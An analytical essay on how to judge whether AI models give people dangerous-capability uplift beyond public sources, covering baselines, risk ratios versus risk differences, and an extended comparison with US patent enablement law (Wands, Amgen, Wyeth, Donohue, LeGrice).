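# Judging dangerous-capability uplift against what public sources already enable

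## What uplift is, and why public sources are the yardstick

An uplift evaluation tests whether an AI model makes people better at a dangerous task than they would be without it. AI companies and government institutes run these tests mainly in biology and chemistry, where the worry is that a model could help someone make a weapon. Companies use the results when deciding how to release a model and how heavily to guard it.

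In a typical case, a tester asks a model about a dangerous subject, and an expert confirms that the model's detailed answer is correct. The company then has to decide whether the answer matters. The transcript isn't enough to decide this, because the same content may be in a textbook, on the first page of search results, or in a journal that only specialists would think to open. If an ordinary search would have given the asker the same help, the model added nothing.

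Some early work did not compare models with public sources. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 exercise in which three small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack. The researchers who ran it concluded that such models would make very dangerous agents widely accessible. But they had no group working from ordinary online sources, so nobody knows how much of what the students learned they could have found with a search engine. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that reports of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output, also rarely measure what a motivated person could do with standard web search.

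### Uplift, baseline and marginal risk

Uplift is how much better a person performs a task with an AI model than without it. Vaccaro and colleagues define harmful uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already enable. They want evaluators to ask whether a model adds to the harmful things people can do, rather than whether it ever emits dangerous content. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, likewise describes controlled studies that compare people who have a model with people who have existing tools such as internet search.

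The term is used less consistently than these definitions suggest. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the UK's AI safety institute ties uplift studies to bad actors, the research organization RAND counts any gain in human performance, and OpenAI has used the word for improvement from one model version to the next. The same guidelines avoid "uplift" as a main label because it presupposes a positive effect. The objection is fair, since a model can make a beginner spend a day on the wrong approach. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) found that models in one laboratory trial frequently gave incorrect advice. The term has remained in use, so "uplift" can refer to a measured effect that is zero or negative.

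The baseline is how well people do without the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that this term is also ambiguous, since some writers use it to mean an earlier measurement of the same participants and others a separate group without AI. A claim about what the model caused requires the separate group, with participants assigned at random, because people often improve on a second attempt and a before-and-after comparison would count that improvement as an effect of the model. From here on, the baseline is the performance of an internet-only group, whose participants may use ordinary online sources but no AI model.

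The baseline for uplift is what people can do with public sources, because libraries and search engines remain available even if a company withholds its model. The company's decision affects only what the model adds to those sources. A comparison with people who had no sources would credit the model with information they could already have found in textbooks.

This yardstick changes over time, though. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines increasingly have AI built in, so an internet-only group may be getting unintended AI help. The measured uplift then shrinks even if the model is as helpful as before. An evaluator could drop the AI-free baseline and compare each model with the one before it, but that hides slow growth. If every release raises a success rate by a fifth over the previous release, no single step looks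 alarming, but after ten releases the rate has grown about sixfold.

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to the risk that exists without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) used the term for models whose weights anyone can download, and measured the added risk against either closed models or older technology such as web search. The two comparisons can give different results, because an open model may add little risk beyond that of a closed model of similar ability, while both add a lot beyond that of web search.

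Uplift also differs from marginal risk. Uplift concerns performance on a task, and converting it to risk requires estimates of how many people would try, how many the authorities would stop, and what would happen if an attempt succeeded. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, makes this conversion for attacks by one person or a very small group. The scenario supposes that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of people with a science or engineering bachelor's degree who could make a virus in a laboratory, and also helps with planning an attack. Righetti's estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack then rises from 0.15% to about 1%. The 90% ranges are very wide (0.02% to 1.4% before and 0.15% to 13% after), and much of the estimate depends on quantities that no uplift test measures.

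A novice has no training or practice in the field a task belongs to. An expert has both, often a doctorate and years of lab work. These labels are loose. The novices in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) were employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab, where people handle liquids and living cells. They had no experience of the task, but a national laboratory's staff don't represent the general public. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is still debated whether models mostly speed up people who already have expertise or let beginners do things they otherwise couldn't. The distinction matters for the yardstick because a public source can be all that an expert needs and useless to a novice, so the same task has a different baseline for each.

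### The risk ratio and the risk difference

Let p₀ be the share of the internet-only group who succeed at a task, and p₁ the share who succeed in the group with the model. There are two common ways to compare them:

Risk ratio = p₁ ÷ p₀

Risk difference = p₁ − p₀

The names come from medicine, where "risk" usually means a patient's chance of falling ill. Here it means a participant's chance of succeeding at the task, not how dangerous the task is.

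In an invented example, 1% of people succeed at a hard task with the internet and 3% succeed with the model. On an easier task, 40% succeed with the internet and 60% with the model. The risk ratios are 3 and 1.5, so by that measure the model helps twice as much on the hard task. The risk differences are 2 and 20 percentage points, which means the model helps ten times as much on the easier task. If 1,000 people attempt each task, the model produces 20 extra successes on the hard task and 200 on the easier one.

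Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the ratio as the primary measure, partly because it has no units and so can be compared across studies that score people differently. I think they overrate the ratio.

The zero point of a rating scale is arbitrary. A rise from 2 to 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 is a doubling, but if the graders relabel the scale 0 to 4, the same rise becomes a tripling. Success rates don't have this problem, but p₁ can't exceed 100%, so the ratio can't exceed 1 ÷ p₀. Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect a safety study should be able to detect. If more than 20% of the internet-only group succeed, even a model that helps every participant succeed can't reach that ratio.

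When the baseline is low, the ratio is unstable. With 100 people in each group, a 1% baseline means one person succeeded. If that person had failed, the baseline would be zero and the ratio infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign of a new capability that deserves the highest scrutiny. That makes sense if the unaided chance of success really is zero, but a small study can't show that it is. If nobody succeeds in a group of 20, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

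The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking of who gains most. In the table, the shares of people who could make a virus in a laboratory before and after the AI advance are Righetti's assumptions, and the last three columns are calculated from them.

| Group | People | Before | After | Risk ratio | Risk difference | Extra people able |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 2 | 20 points | 30,000 |
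| Science and engineering bachelors | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 11 | 10 points | 2 million |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 10 | 0.9 points | 1.8 million |

The PhDs gain most by risk difference and least by risk ratio, and they add the fewest people. These figures are one author's assumptions, but the arithmetic would be the same with measured data. If a study reports p₀, p₁ and the size of each group, readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

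### Published, findable, understandable, usable

When people call information public, they may mean that someone has published it, that a person looking for it could find it, that this person could understand it, or that this person could act on it and get the intended result. They often fail to distinguish these meanings.

A harmless laboratory skill shows the gaps. A pipette, the hand-held tool for measuring small volumes, tends to deliver too little of a thick liquid such as glycerol. Manufacturers publish the remedy in their technical notes. A beginner who doesn't know that thickness is the cause will search for advice on faulty pipettes and may never find those notes. One who does find them still has to work out what "reverse pipetting" requires the thumb to do, and then needs practice to do it evenly forty times in a row.

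A model can help people find and understand information even when every fact in its answer has been in print for decades. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that weapons-related information is already on the internet, but says models let novices find it and put it in context faster than they could by searching. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, told Transformer in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there is "a pretty stark qualitative difference" between getting a synthesized answer to a typed question and hunting for the pieces yourself. The article's writer, who has a PhD in neuroscience, gives a small example of information that can be found but is hard to understand. The writer looked up a half-remembered protein in the public database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and got stuck on the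 codes and confidence scores in the results.

Acting on information is harder still. Romero-Severson and colleagues distinguish knowledge-based uplift, where a model helps someone describe or plan a procedure, from "real uplift", where it improves an untrained person's practical skills enough for them to carry the procedure out. A model may provide a lot of knowledge-based uplift but little real uplift. Transformer reports a trial with 153 novices in which only 5% to 7% of either group finished the core laboratory tasks.

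A crude model connects these gaps to the two measures. Suppose that, with the internet alone, half of all novices find the right instructions, 40% of those understand them, and 5% of those who understand can carry them out. The chance of success is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05, or 1%. Now suppose an AI model enables everyone to find and understand the instructions but doesn't improve their laboratory skills. Success rises to 5%. A written test of understanding would show a jump from 20% to 100%, a risk difference of 80 percentage points, while the difference in the laboratory would be 4 points. The risk ratio is 5 in both places, but this assumes that people who needed the AI to find and understand the instructions are as good at laboratory work as people who didn't, which is doubtful. If those who didn't need it are better at laboratory work, the risk ratio will be lower in the laboratory than on the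 written test.

A model's help can be useful even when the information is already in print, and new information from a model gives no uplift to a person who can't use it. Public availability also matters legally, because California's frontier AI law excludes some publicly accessible information from its definition of catastrophic risk.

### A test from patent law

Patent law has long had to decide what a reader can do with a document. To get a patent, an inventor must describe the invention well enough for others to make and use it. Lawyers call such a description an enabling disclosure. The US patent office (USPTO) manual takes its standard from a 1916 Supreme Court decision: "is the experimentation needed to practice the invention undue or unreasonable?" A skilled reader may need some trial and error, but only a reasonable amount. This looks relevant to uplift because the test concerns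 what a reader could accomplish with the document, not just whether it contains the right words. However, the test is for skilled readers, and much of the worry about AI concerns people without such skill.

Searches turned up no published proposal to apply the patent test to uplift evaluations, so the comparison is original analysis, not an accepted method in either field. The nearest published argument instead concerns how AI affects the patent test. IPWatchdog's *Is AI the Answer for Meeting Patent Enablement Requirements?* (2025) describes an article by Brendan Bargmann and Robert Bohrer, who argue that tools such as AlphaFold 3 can predict many variants of an antibody from one known sequence and so remove the undue experimentation that used to defeat broad patent claims. If they are right, the same document enables more as tools improve, and the baseline shifts for patent examiners as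 it does for evaluators whose internet-only groups use search engines with built-in AI.

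## How patent courts decide that a document enables a skilled reader

A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention for a limited number of years. In return, the inventor publishes an enabling disclosure, so that others can use the invention once the patent expires. Section 112(a) of Title 35 of the US Code requires this disclosure to use "full, clear, concise, and exact terms" that enable a person skilled in the field to make and use the invention. Congress has required something similar since 1790, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023).

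Two parts of a patent matter here. The specification is the description, usually with background, instructions and examples. The claims are numbered sentences at the end that define what the owner can stop others from doing. A court asks whether a skilled person who read the specification could make and use what a claim covers. So it never decides that a document is enabling in general, only that it enables some particular thing, and a specification that enables a narrow claim may not enable a broad one. (Courts apply a looser rule to earlier publications that someone cites to defeat a patent.)

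### The reader and the date

The law calls the reader a person of ordinary skill in the art, where "art" means the technical field. The D.C. Circuit (1950), a federal appeals court, quoted an earlier decision that described such people as having "ordinary or fair information and skill in that particular line". It contrasted them with people of exceptional training and experience.

The skilled reader can be more than one person. According to the USPTO manual, a patent office board considered an invention that combined electronics with fuel injection. The board said the description was good enough if a computer specialist and a fuel injection specialist could carry out the invention together.

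Because the reader already knows the field, the inventor can leave out whatever is common knowledge in it and, according to the manual, should preferably do so. A specification may therefore be legally complete even if a beginner would find gaps in it.

Courts are also careful about whose success counts as evidence. In its guidance on software patents, the USPTO warns examiners about expert witnesses with more than ordinary skill, since they would need less trial and error than the ordinary reader. In one such case, In re Brown, a witness wrote the program an invention needed, but only after several meetings with the inventor. The court couldn't rule out that the inventor had passed on vital information in those meetings, so the witness's success didn't show that the document alone was enough.

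Enablement depends on what a skilled reader knew when the patent application was filed. In the manual's example, a description that would not have been enabling in January 1990 might have been enabling if the inventor had filed the same text in January 1996, because the field had advanced. An inventor can't use a later publication to fill a gap in an earlier application.

Section 112 doesn't mention experimentation. The test of whether the experimentation needed is "undue or unreasonable" comes from Minerals Separation v. Hyde (1916), a Supreme Court case about separating minerals from ore. The skilled reader's result doesn't have to be good enough to sell unless the claim requires it.

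The standard of proof depends on whether the patent has been granted. An examiner who doubts that a description is enabling must first give reasons, and the applicant then has to show that enablement is more likely than not. After a patent is granted, a challenger in court must meet the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence to prove lack of enablement. The same evidence could therefore justify rejecting an application but be too weak to invalidate a granted patent.

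### The eight Wands factors

The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears US patent cases, set out the usual way of deciding whether experimentation is undue in *In re Wands* (1988). It took eight factors, now called the Wands factors, from an earlier decision by a patent office board. Courts don't give the factors fixed weights or add them into a score. Under the USPTO manual, examiners should consider the evidence on all of them, and it is improper to base a rejection on one while ignoring the others.

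The quantity of experimentation is the amount of work the document leaves for the reader. Relevant evidence includes how many candidates the reader would have to test, how hard each test is, and how long skilled people took when they tried.

A court considers how much direction or guidance the specification gives on the steps that matter. The applicant in In re Colianni claimed a method of mending broken bones with "sufficient" ultrasonic energy, but didn't define a sufficient dose or explain how to choose the intensity, frequency or duration. The court found that the specification didn't enable the method.

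Working examples describe what the inventor actually did. An inventor may also include prophetic examples, which only predict results, or give no examples at all. In Gould v. Quigg, the application described a light amplifier that nobody had yet built, and the court ruled that this alone did not prove the description inadequate. A laboratory or animal experiment can count as a working example of a medical use if people in the field accept that its results correlate with that use, even if the correlation isn't exact.

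The nature of the invention determines which field's practitioners the court should consider. Under the manual, examiners should define the field by the problem to be solved rather than by the industry that uses the invention.

Evidence on the state of the prior art consists mainly of papers, patents and products from before the filing date, but later evidence can show that the field still could not do something. In re Goodman concerned a 1985 application for a method of producing proteins in any plant cell. The claim failed partly because the examiner had evidence that, as late as 1987, the method was still not enabled in one of the two main groups of flowering plants.

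The relative skill of people in the field is a separate factor, because a field can have a rich literature while its ordinary practitioners have little training. The usual evidence is expert testimony, which is most useful when it describes what ordinary practitioners routinely did at the time and how long it took. Courts give little weight to an expert's unsupported opinion that a skilled person "could" have built something.

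Predictability is how well a skilled person can tell what a change will do before trying it. Courts generally treat mechanics and electronics as predictable, and chemical reactions and effects on the body as much less so. The less predictable the field, the more guidance the inventor has to provide. In Enzo v. Calgene, the inventors had used a technique to control three genes in one species of bacteria but claimed it for a broad range of organisms. The court relied partly on their failures with other genes and cell types, and concluded that the patents gave readers no more than an "invitation" to experiment.

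The last factor, the breadth of the claims, is how much the inventor wants to control compared with what the specification would let a reader do. This makes open-ended ranges risky. In MagSil v. Hitachi, the patent covered devices whose electrical resistance changed by "at least" 10%. Skilled people at the filing date couldn't have gone far beyond 10%, and the field took nearly 12 years to exceed 600%. The claim also covered those later devices, so the court found it invalid.

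### 2.8% or 44%

The Wands case concerned a laboratory test for hepatitis B. Jack Wands and colleagues had found that IgM antibodies worked unusually well in such tests, and they claimed test methods that used any IgM antibody that bound tightly enough to a protein on the virus's surface. To get one, a reader had to fuse antibody-making mouse cells with tumour cells. This produced cell lines that kept growing and each made a single antibody, and the reader then had to screen them for one with the right properties.

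The patent office accepted that the starting materials were available and that the methods were well known or adequately described, but objected that the results were too unreliable. Before filing, the inventors carried out ten cell fusions. The first four produced nothing, and the next six produced 143 cell lines whose antibodies bound strongly to the target. The inventors tested nine of these further and froze the rest. Four of the nine fell within the claim, three were of the wrong type, and two were of the right type, but the inventors never measured precisely how tightly their antibodies bound.

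The two sides agreed on these facts and disagreed about what to count.

| What counts as an attempt | Successes | Attempts | Success rate | Who counted this way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A cell line that the inventors kept | 4 | 143 | 2.8% | Patent office |
| A cell fusion before filing | 2 | 10 | 20% | Patent office |
| A cell line that the inventors fully screened | 4 | 9 | 44% | Wands |
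| The whole procedure, from mouse to antibody | 3 | 3 | 100% | Federal Circuit |

How hard the task looked depended on the choice of denominator. With a 2.8% success rate, a reader would have to test about 36 cell lines on average to find one that worked, compared with just over two at 44%.

The Federal Circuit thought it unfair to count the 134 frozen cell lines as failures, because nobody knew whether they would have worked. Under the patent office's approach, an inventor who made and stored more cell lines would seem to have a less reliable method. The court also thought that people in this field would define an experiment as the entire attempt to make an antibody against a given target, not the screening of one cell line. The inventors had completed three such attempts, one of them after filing, and succeeded each time. In a footnote, the court added that even a 2.8% success rate would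 not have forced it to find the experimentation undue, because no numerical cutoff can settle the matter alone.

The court was right to reject the 2.8% success rate, which assumes that only four of the 143 cell lines worked. If that were true and the inventors had picked nine lines at random, the chance that all four would be among them is about 1 in 130,000. But the patent office pointed out that nobody had shown the choice was random. If the inventors had picked the most promising lines, the 44% success rate among those nine would be too high for the whole collection. Even with random selection, the sample is small, and four successes out of nine fit a true rate from about 14% to 79% at the 95% confidence level. Three successes out of three are also weaker evidence than they look, because a procedure that worked only 30% of the time would produce that result about one time in 37.

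The court's count also left out the first four fusions. The inventors explained that they hadn't yet learned to fuse cells properly, and the judges found this reasonable because the next six all worked and fusion was a familiar technique in the field. This makes sense in a test about skilled readers, who already have that technique, but for a beginner the four failures would be part of the task. Anyone scoring a laboratory trial of AI uplift also has to decide what counts as an attempt.

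Judge Pauline Newman dissented in part. The inventors had claimed the use of all such antibodies, and she agreed with the patent office that four antibodies with the desired properties, out of 143, were too little support for such a broad claim.

### Time, money and routine work

Courts haven't set a limit on how long a reader can spend. They consider the time and cost along with the kind of work involved.

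The best-known case in which the time was too long is *White Consolidated Industries v. Vega Servo-Control* (1983). The patent covered a computer system for controlling machine tools, in which an operator could change the program while it ran. The system needed a translator, software that turned the operator's instructions into machine code. The inventors named one suitable translator, SPLIT, but didn't describe how it worked. SPLIT was their employer's trade secret, available only by buying it from that company.

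A skilled programmer testified that writing a translator of this kind would take one and a half to two person-years (one to two, according to the USPTO manual). The Federal Circuit called this "clearly unreasonable". White objected that the estimate was for a commercially profitable product and that other translators were already on sale. The court replied that a skilled reader could not have learned from the patent which of them would work. The inventors' employer had publicly doubted that other programming systems were compatible with the feature that let operators change a running program.

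In United States v. Telectronics, by contrast, the reader needed studies that would take 6 to 12 months and cost about $50,000, and the court held that these figures alone did not show undue experimentation. The eighteen months in White is not much longer than a year, so the length of the work can't fully explain the different outcomes. The Telectronics patent described one version of the device and a method for working out the right dose, which a reader would have spent those months applying, whereas White's reader had to create a missing component. In an easier case, a court apparently accepted a description from which a skilled programmer had written the necessary program in four hours.

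Complex experimentation isn't undue if people in the field routinely do it. The Wands opinion relied on this principle because antibody researchers expected to screen many cell lines to find a good one. Lengthy experimentation can also be acceptable if the inventor provides enough direction. A drawback of this test is its heavy dependence on testimony about a field's habits, since an outsider can't work out the answer from the number of hours.

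### Missing materials and parts

Written instructions may be useless if the invention depends on a living thing that the reader can't obtain. In re Argoudelis concerned two new antibiotics that the inventors made with a particular microorganism. The court recognized that no description could tell a reader how to find the same organism in nature. The inventors solved this by depositing a sample in a public collection that would supply it to others. In Wands, the Federal Circuit held that inventors don't need a deposit if readers can get the organisms from readily available sources or derive them from available materials by routine screening.

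A similar rule applies to equipment and chemicals. If a method requires an apparatus that readers can't readily get, the inventor has to describe the apparatus well enough for them to make it. White argued that SPLIT was available to anyone willing to pay. The Federal Circuit rejected this because the seller could have kept control of the invention after the patent expired by refusing to sell. An inventor may name a secret component without describing it only if skilled readers know of and can get suitable substitutes, or can develop one without undue experimentation.

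A description can be inadequate even when every component is available. The applicant in In re Scarbrough described a system by naming familiar components, such as a computer and a timing mechanism, and stating their general functions. The court found that a reader would need to do an unreasonable amount of work to discover how to make them operate together. The USPTO manual states more generally that proving each component is old doesn't prove that a skilled person would know how to connect them, so an inventor who cites an earlier patent for each one may still have to explain the connections.

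### Why a broader claim needs more enabling

In Amgen v. Sanofi (2023), the Supreme Court considered what an inventor must disclose to claim an entire class of things. The case concerned antibody drugs that lower cholesterol by blocking PCSK9, a protein that destroys the receptors responsible for removing "bad" cholesterol from the blood. Amgen and Sanofi had each patented one such antibody by its exact amino acid sequence. Amgen then obtained patents on every antibody that binds to a certain region of PCSK9 and blocks it, and sued Sanofi for infringing them.

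Amgen's patents contained the sequences of 26 antibodies, while the class potentially included millions. Amgen offered two methods for finding the others. A reader could generate candidates and test whether each bound to the right place and blocked the protein, or start from a known antibody, replace selected amino acids and test the result. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court didn't dispute that Amgen had enabled the 26, or that the two methods could in theory produce the whole class. But nobody could reliably predict which changes would preserve an antibody's function, so readers would have to make and test one candidate after another. The justices called the methods little more than "two research assignments" and unanimously held the claims invalid.

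The Court relied on much older cases. Samuel Morse could patent the telegraph systems he had invented, but not every use of electric current to communicate at a distance. Another patent covered electric lamps with a filament of any "carbonized fibrous or textile material", although most such materials didn't work. The Court concluded from these cases that the more an inventor claims, the more the inventor must enable. But a few examples may be enough to enable a whole class if the inventor also identifies a general quality that makes the class suitable for the purpose.

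Critics quoted by the Congressional Research Service argue that the ruling weakens the incentive to make fundamental discoveries, because the most important ones tend to cover the most antibodies. Supporters answer that inventors should get patents on what they did, not on what someone else could do.

Later in 2023, the Federal Circuit applied the Supreme Court's Amgen ruling in Baxalta v. Genentech. Baxalta had disclosed the sequences of 11 antibodies and claimed all those that performed certain functions. IP Update's *Beware Enablement of Genus Antibody Claims* reports that the court found this claim, too, could cover millions of antibodies, which readers would have to find by the same kind of trial and error. Baxalta argued that ruling against it would be inconsistent with Wands. According to Mondaq's *Invalidity of a Patent Claiming Antibodies Characterized by Their Function*, the judges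 replied that they had already explained how the facts of Wands and Amgen differed. They kept the Wands factors and saw no meaningful difference between "undue" experimentation and the Supreme Court's "unreasonable" experimentation.

Wands and Amgen are hard to reconcile. The Wands majority accepted the disclosure because each complete run of the procedure had produced at least one suitable antibody. Readers of Amgen's patent could also have found a suitable antibody by screening, but the Supreme Court required the patent to enable them to make the whole class. Judge Newman had argued for a similar requirement in Wands in 1988, and her argument would probably have a better chance today.

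### From laboratory data to patients

Two Federal Circuit decisions from 2026 apply these rules to medical treatments, with opposite results. Teva v. Eli Lilly, decided in April, concerned a method of treating headaches with a class of antibodies, of which Teva's specification disclosed only one. The Federal Circuit reversed the trial judge, who had overruled a jury verdict for Teva. Teva had claimed a use of the antibodies, not the antibodies themselves, and Venable (2026) reports the court's comment that the case "would resemble Amgen" under different claims. On the evidence, a skilled reader could have understood from the specification that all the antibodies in the class treat headache. Cooley's *What Teva v. Eli Lilly Means for Written Description and Enablement* (2026) adds that the trial judge had given too little weight to the field's established background knowledge.

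In July, the court reached the opposite result in *Wyeth LLC v. AstraZeneca Pharmaceuticals LP* (2026). Wyeth's patents covered a treatment for lung cancers that resisted two existing drugs. The treatment was a daily dose of any compound that attached permanently to a particular spot on a protein involved in tumour growth. A jury had awarded Wyeth $107.5 million, but the trial judge found the patents invalid for lack of enablement, and the Federal Circuit agreed.

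Wyeth described three compounds and showed that they killed cancer cells in the laboratory. It gave no example of a human dose, only a projected total of about 1 to 1,000 milligrams a day and a range of about 0.5 to 1,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. For a 70-kilogram patient, the second range runs from 35 milligrams to 70 grams, so most of it lies far above the top of the first. Wyeth didn't explain where the numbers came from or how to choose among them, and wrote that a skilled person would know the effective dose for each patient.

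The trial evidence further weakened Wyeth's case. For at least two of the three compounds, every dose in Wyeth's ranges that was high enough to work was more than patients could tolerate. One inventor agreed that the laboratory experiments used concentrations five times higher than patients could receive. The judges required some way for a reader to get from the laboratory results to a daily dose for a patient, because that was what Wyeth had claimed. They didn't demand clinical trials or the safety standards of drug regulators.

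Wyeth also pointed to earlier studies, animal experiments and later clinical experience as evidence that skilled people could have found suitable doses. The Federal Circuit answered that the specification itself had to teach this. Common knowledge may supplement a description, but it can't replace the guidance the inventor was supposed to add. So a court may find that a patent isn't enabling even if a skilled reader could succeed by relying on knowledge the inventor never supplied. The legal test measures what a document contributes as well as what a reader can do with it.

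The National Law Review's *Federal Circuit Finds Method-of-Treatment Claims Including In Vivo Dosing Limitations Are Not* (2026) notes that the court didn't discuss the Wands factors in this decision. According to the article, the wording of the claims probably doesn't fully explain why Teva won and Wyeth lost, since both companies had claimed an effective amount of a drug for a human patient. The article attributes the results more to how the two companies had described the problem. Teva's specification supported the view that the whole class of antibodies worked, while Wyeth's made dosing look complicated and different for every patient.

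A patent also requires that the invention not be obvious. Helm and Murray (2026) explain in *Fed. Circ. In July* that companies often meet this requirement by stressing how unpredictable human dosing is. The same argument makes it harder to claim that a skilled reader could find the dose by routine work. Wyeth had written that the precise amounts were "peculiar to each individual", and the judges quoted the phrase as evidence that its instructions were inadequate.

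## When earlier public material counts as enabling, and as findable

An inventor can describe an invention perfectly and still fail to get a patent because the public already had it. Anything public before the relevant date is prior art. If a single earlier source disclosed everything in a claim, and a skilled reader could have made the claimed thing from it, the source "anticipates" the claim, and the claim is invalid.

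The rules on prior art are closer to the uplift question than the rules about what an inventor must write. In Wyeth, the judges refused to let outside knowledge replace the guidance that the company should have put in its patent. In a dispute over prior art, nobody is seeking a patent based on the old document, so the court can ask what a skilled person could have done with it at the time. An uplift evaluator asks much the same about people who have the internet but no model.

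### What a reader may add

The usual test comes from Judge Miller's opinion in *In re John A. Donohue* (1985). Donohue wanted a patent on compounds for making plastic films and fibres. The chemists Yujiro Nomura and Yoshito Takeuchi had already listed two of these compounds in a 1970 paper, but they explained how to make only the other ten compounds on their list.

The patent office filled the gap by citing an earlier patent and a textbook, which explained in general terms how to turn compounds like one of the ten into acids like the one Donohue claimed. Donohue's expert then wrote to Takeuchi, who replied that the team had never made the two compounds. The Federal Circuit held that this didn't matter, because the public possesses an invention if a skilled person could have made it from the published description and what they already knew, whether or not anyone has.

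Anticipation normally requires a single source, so Donohue objected to the patent office's use of three. Judge Miller answered that the paper alone contained every feature of the claim. The office had cited the other two only to show that chemists already knew how to make what the paper described.

This test is generous because nobody had to show that a chemist with the 1970 paper would have thought to open that particular patent or textbook. For a beginner, connecting the sources may be the hardest part of the task, and a chatbot can do it in one answer.

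### Roses and cotton seeds

Sometimes people can't reproduce a thing from published descriptions, however much they read. Judge Smith's opinion in *Application of Edward Burton LeGrice* (1962) concerned two roses, Dusky Maiden and Charming Maid, that LeGrice had bred in England. The National Rose Society had described them in its annuals for 1949 and 1954, and catalogues had printed colour pictures. When LeGrice applied for US patents in 1958, the patent office refused because the same roses, as everyone agreed, had already appeared in print.

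The appeals court reversed the refusal because a breeder couldn't have recreated either rose from the descriptions. Breeders make a new rose by crossing two parents, and every seed from the cross inherits a different mixture of genes. The 1954 annual named Charming Maid's parents, but a breeder who repeated the cross would have got different roses. Growers can copy a rose exactly from cuttings, but only if they already have the plant.

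The USPTO manual gives another explanation, that the publications left out the grafting process needed to reproduce the rose. This is misleading because the opinion rests on the breeders' inability to recreate the variety from any description. The difference matters for uplift because a model can supply instructions missing from a publication but not the plant itself.

The patent office had relied on a Supreme Court case about corsets. An English specification from 1854 described a woven corset with pockets for the whalebones. Although it didn't explain how to weave one, the Supreme Court found that it defeated a later patent. Judge Smith pointed out that corset makers already knew how to weave such a corset. Rose breeders had no comparable knowledge, although the judge allowed that they might one day gain it through advances in genetics.

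Thirty years later, the patent office's appeal board reached the opposite result for a cotton plant in *Ex parte Norman J.P. Thomson* (1992). Thomson was trying to patent a variety called Siokra, which two articles had described in 1986. Breeding it took at least 12 steps that the articles didn't explain, but the board replied that Thomson was claiming the cotton rather than a way of breeding it. A grower who read the articles could have bought Siokra seeds, which were on the Australian market for the 1985–86 season, and planted them to grow more Siokra. Seeds from LeGrice's roses, by contrast, wouldn't have produced the same roses.

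Thomson objected that sales in Australia couldn't count, because the law at the time barred a patent only if the product had been on sale in the United States. The board said it was using the sales as evidence of what a reader could obtain. It also noted that Thomson's own description was hardly more instructive than the articles. The application was enabling only because Thomson had deposited seeds in a public collection.

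So the same words can be enabling or useless, depending on what readers can buy. In LeGrice, the 1954 annual listed the breeder as Charming Maid's distributor, and nurseries may well have been selling it. The Thomson board noted that the LeGrice court had no evidence of commercial availability. With such evidence, the court might have decided differently.

The law here isn't entirely settled. In re Elsner (2004) concerned a plant that had been sold in Germany and described in an official gazette. According to the USPTO manual, the Federal Circuit agreed that foreign sales could make up for an inadequate publication, and sent the case back for findings on whether skilled growers could have learned of the sales and reproduced the plant. But Klarquist's *Prior Art*, a law firm's digest of court decisions, notes a remark in Elsner that the result would be different for a utility patent, the ordinary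 kind. Thomson had applied for a utility patent, so the remark casts some doubt on the board's reasoning.

### Naming a result, and failing to get it

A document can name a result accurately without giving readers a way to reach it. *Elan Pharmaceuticals Inc v. Mayo Foundation for Medical Education and Research* (2003) concerned Elan's patent on laboratory mice that carried a human gene mutation linked to early Alzheimer's disease. In an earlier patent, Mullan had described the mutation, stated that an animal could carry it, and listed the known methods of transferring genes, with references to the scientific literature.

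Elan argued that Mullan hadn't indicated which method, if any, would produce the mouse. The Mayo Foundation replied that Elan had eventually succeeded with one of the methods Mullan listed. The trial judge had ruled for Mayo without directly considering enablement. The Federal Circuit reversed that ruling and told the trial court to decide whether a skilled person could have produced the mouse from Mullan's patent without undue experimentation. Judge Newman explained that the accuracy of Mullan's summary of the field, which nobody disputed, was not the issue.

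Mayo's argument relies partly on hindsight. Once somebody has succeeded, it is easy to pick out the method that worked from a list. A reader at the time would have had to try the methods without knowing whether any would work. Courts have been wary of long lists for the same reason. Judge Smith cited an earlier ruling that publishing "theoretical lists of hundreds or thousands of possible compounds" can't block a patent for people who later discover them.

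Failed attempts by skilled people to follow a document are some of the best evidence that it isn't enabling. In re Wiggins (1973) concerned compounds that earlier researchers had named in print but reported they couldn't make. Judge Miller called such failures "strong evidence" against enablement and distinguished them from the lack of any attempt in Donohue's case, which isn't evidence either way.

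These failures count as evidence because the people involved had both the skill and the published information. A beginner's failure would prove little in a patent case. Even a few failures by skilled people can mislead. If a method works for half of the skilled people who try it, a group of three will all fail one time in eight.

A patent applicant doesn't have to rule out every possible way of making a compound. In In re Hoeksema (1968), an expert stated that nothing in an earlier patent indicated that its process could make the claimed compound, and that the process probably couldn't be adapted to do so. According to the USPTO manual, the court accepted this as sufficient. Proving that every known process would fail would have been practically impossible.

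### Who has to prove it

When a patent examiner rejects an application based on an earlier publication, the examiner may presume without checking that the publication is enabling, and the applicant then has to offer evidence that it isn't. The Federal Circuit established this rule in *In re Antor Media* (2012), which extended an existing presumption from patents to all printed publications.

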